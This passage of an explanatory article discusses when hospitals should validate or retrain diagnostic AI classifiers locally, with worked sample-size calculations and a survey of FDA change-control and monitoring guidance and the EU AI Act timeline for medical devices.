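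For most diagnostic imaging, the two positions are compatible. A hospital can buy a model that has done well at many sites and still check its threshold locally. Youssef and colleagues object mainly to treating an external test as final proof. A model that has failed at several hospitals would also be a poor candidate for a local test.

### When a local model is more accurate

Whether a hospital should train its own model depends on how much hospitals differ and how many patients it has. In the earlier example of the ideal weight for a lung shadow, 1,000 patients from one hospital gave a standard error of 0.1, so n patients would give √(10/n). A shared model trained on data from very many hospitals has a weight very close to the average ideal weight, so its error at each hospital is roughly the difference between that hospital's ideal weight and the average. The local model has the smaller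 typical error once 10/n is less than the variance of the ideal weight between hospitals.

| Standard deviation between hospitals | Local patients needed to beat the shared model |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4,000 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 |
| 0.30 | 111 |

In effect, the argument from biology is that diagnostic tasks belong in the first row of the table, while Futoma and colleagues' examples belong in the last. A hospital can also start from the shared weight and move it towards the local estimate, roughly as fine-tuning does. With a standard deviation of 0.30 and 111 patients, the shared and local weights each have a typical error of 0.30, and their average has a typical error of about 0.21. A real network would need far more patients than the table suggests, but the same comparison applies.

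Evidence from intensive care fits the last row. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* found that simple models trained only on a hospital's own data often outperformed complex models trained elsewhere. These models predict patient outcomes, which depend heavily on local practice, so the finding may not apply to reading X-rays.

### What a local check costs

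Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a classifier's sensitivity is really 0.90, with a 95% margin of error of 0.05. The number of diseased patients it needs is

n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 138

or about 140. If 1% of patients have the disease, the clinic has to examine about 14,000 people to find that many. The table gives rounded figures for other margins and prevalences.

| Margin of error | Diseased patients | Total at 20% prevalence | Total at 5% | Total at 1% |
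|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 35 | 175 | 700 | 3,500 |
| ±0.05 | 140 | 700 | 2,800 | 14,000 |
| ±0.03 | 385 | 1,925 | 7,700 | 38,500 |

A hospital department where a fifth of patients have the disease could finish the check within months. A clinic that screens 2,000 people a year at 1% prevalence would need seven years, and by then it might have replaced both the scanner and the classifier. A breast screening programme would need about 17,500 women if its cancer rate were similar to that in the AI arm of the MASAI trial, where doctors found cancer in about 8 women in 1,000, either at screening or before the next round.

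The clinic also has to find the patients the classifier misses. If specificity is 0.90 as well, the classifier flags 126 of the 140 diseased people and 1,386 of the healthy ones. The 14 missed patients are among 12,488 people with negative results, most of whom would not normally have further tests. Testing a random sample of 1,000 of them would find only about one missed case, so sampling saves little testing. The clinic has to wait for the disease to become apparent or link its records to a disease registry.

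An archive of past cases makes the check much faster. A hospital that has already diagnosed 140 patients can run the classifier on their old images in a day, which is the first step of Youssef and colleagues' procedure. But some of those images may come from a scanner the hospital no longer uses, and the archive contains only the cases that doctors eventually found.

A smaller check can still detect a severe failure. Suppose a clinic collects 20 diseased patients and raises an alarm if the classifier detects 14 or fewer. If the true sensitivity is 0.90, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%. If sensitivity has fallen to 0.60, as it nearly did in the earlier example of the paler images, the clinic has an 87% chance of noticing, but it has only a 20% chance of noticing a fall to 0.80. At 1% prevalence, this check requires about 2,000 people instead of 14,000, so many clinics that could never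 estimate sensitivity precisely could still run it.

These figures weaken two claims for recurring local validation. Youssef and colleagues write that local validation can robustly assess fairness, but a clinic would need about 277 diseased patients of each sex to estimate the difference in sensitivity between men and women to within 0.05. At 1% prevalence, that means roughly 55,000 people in total. They also write that even small amounts of local data can be valuable for adapting a model. That may be true, but testing the adapted model takes further cases, and each repeat test needs new ones.

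Small clinics could pool their results. Ten clinics with the same scanner would need only 14 diseased patients each to estimate their average sensitivity to within 0.05, although the average could hide one clinic where the classifier fails. Clinics in poorer regions may not have enough records even for this. In *Generalisability through local validation*, which discusses a South Korean model for a deformity of the optic disc, Mitchell, Dee and Celi warn that repeatedly leaving data-poor regions out of research could perpetuate global health inequity. Requiring every clinic to validate its own model could have the same effect, because clinics unable to do so would go without the software.

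### US rules on updates and monitoring

In the United States, manufacturers generally need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review significant changes to a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer change an approved device without a further submission if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

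FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance for AI devices, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact. For example, a manufacturer might plan to choose a new threshold for each new type of scanner and commit to releasing each threshold only if sensitivity stays above 0.88 on a specified test.

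A change control plan could allow much of what supporters of local models want. The planned changes can be global or local, and automatic or manual (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). But FDA has been cautious. By November 2024 it had authorised change control plans but no adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported.

A change control plan covers changes to the software, so it doesn't help if a hospital replaces its scanner and keeps using the same classifier. Detecting a resulting drop in performance requires monitoring, on which FDA has so far published mostly drafts and questions. In a draft guidance of January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, FDA warned that performance may degrade in use and advised manufacturers to have a monitoring plan. Later that year, FDA asked how to measure the performance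 of AI devices in use in its *Request For Public Comment*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. Replies were due by 1 December 2025, according to Law (2025) in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*.

RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the FDA, in its request for comments, acknowledged that current test methods do not effectively predict how devices will behave in changing clinical settings. The agency asked about topics including performance metrics, sources of data after a device's release, and what should trigger a response. Manufacturers generally saw no need for new rules. They argued that existing quality systems, which already cover complaints and faulty products, are enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. These systems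 would probably catch a classifier that crashes, but they are less likely to catch one that misses more cancers than before, because patients and doctors may not know there is anything to complain about.

According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, FDA's guidance priorities for 2026 include frameworks for evaluating performance in use, but these are still to come. FDA's published documents therefore recommend monitoring but do not create a general duty to measure a classifier's sensitivity at each clinic.

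### EU rules after the 2026 Omnibus

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the following dates.

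| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws can replace parts of the Act |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

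Manufacturers had argued about whether medical devices should remain under the high-risk rules, but the law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that they do. The Omnibus moved only machinery to a separate regime. A diagnostic classifier counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the EU's medical device laws require a third party to assess it. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body, describes the result as parallel requirements under both sets of laws.

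Many existing products may be exempt from the new duties for years. Under the Omnibus, a system that was on the market before 2 August 2028 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, and the manufacturer can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by a 2030 deadline, which could matter to public hospitals if they count as public authorities. A private clinic could in principle buy a classifier in 2031 that has never had to satisfy Article 15. The rule may also discourage manufacturers from making major improvements to old models, since a significant change would make all the duties apply.

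Article 15 may apply only in part. The Commission can limit Articles 9 to 15 for particular products if other EU laws already provide equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It is not yet clear how this will affect diagnostic software.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the robustness requirement is too vague for manufacturers to know what they must demonstrate. The Act leaves the details to technical standards, but the planned standards are also general, and the next robustness standard they discuss covers only neural networks. They recommend adding standards for each field, supported by a shared collection of tests that developers can add to. For a medical system, such a standard might require stable performance across scanner models, patient sizes and radiation doses in CT. This would resemble the specifications that Xian and colleagues want developers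 to write for each task. The late arrival of standards is one reason given in the Omnibus for postponing the high-risk duties, so a more specific standard could still be in place before those duties begin.

### Whether the rules require evidence from different sites

Neither regime has an explicit general rule requiring a diagnostic classifier to pass a test at hospitals unlike those that supplied its training data. The closest US provision is in the guidance on change control plans. According to Ballard Spahr, the law firm of Brown and Szewczyk, it recommends that developers use representative data and keep test sets, drawn from multiple sites, separate from the training data. But the guidance is nonbinding, and the "multiple sites" could be three university hospitals that also supplied training data. FDA reviewers can ask for stronger evidence about an individual product.

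Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closer than Article 15. It requires training and test data to take account of the geographical and other settings in which the system is meant to be used, as far as its purpose requires. A manufacturer that intends to sell to rural clinics would therefore have to consider them. It might do so by adding rural patients to both the training and test sets. This would be good practice, but it would not show how the classifier performs at a clinic with no patients in the training data.

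The EU's duty to monitor devices after sale and FDA's change control plans both apply to manufacturers, who often have no access to a clinic's confirmed diagnoses. A clinic that wants evidence from sites like its own will usually have to request it before buying. It could ask for sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold, separately for each test hospital, along with that hospital's scanner and patient mix. It could also make the purchase depend on a silent run, with the vendor paying for patient follow-up if the clinic is too small to do so alone.
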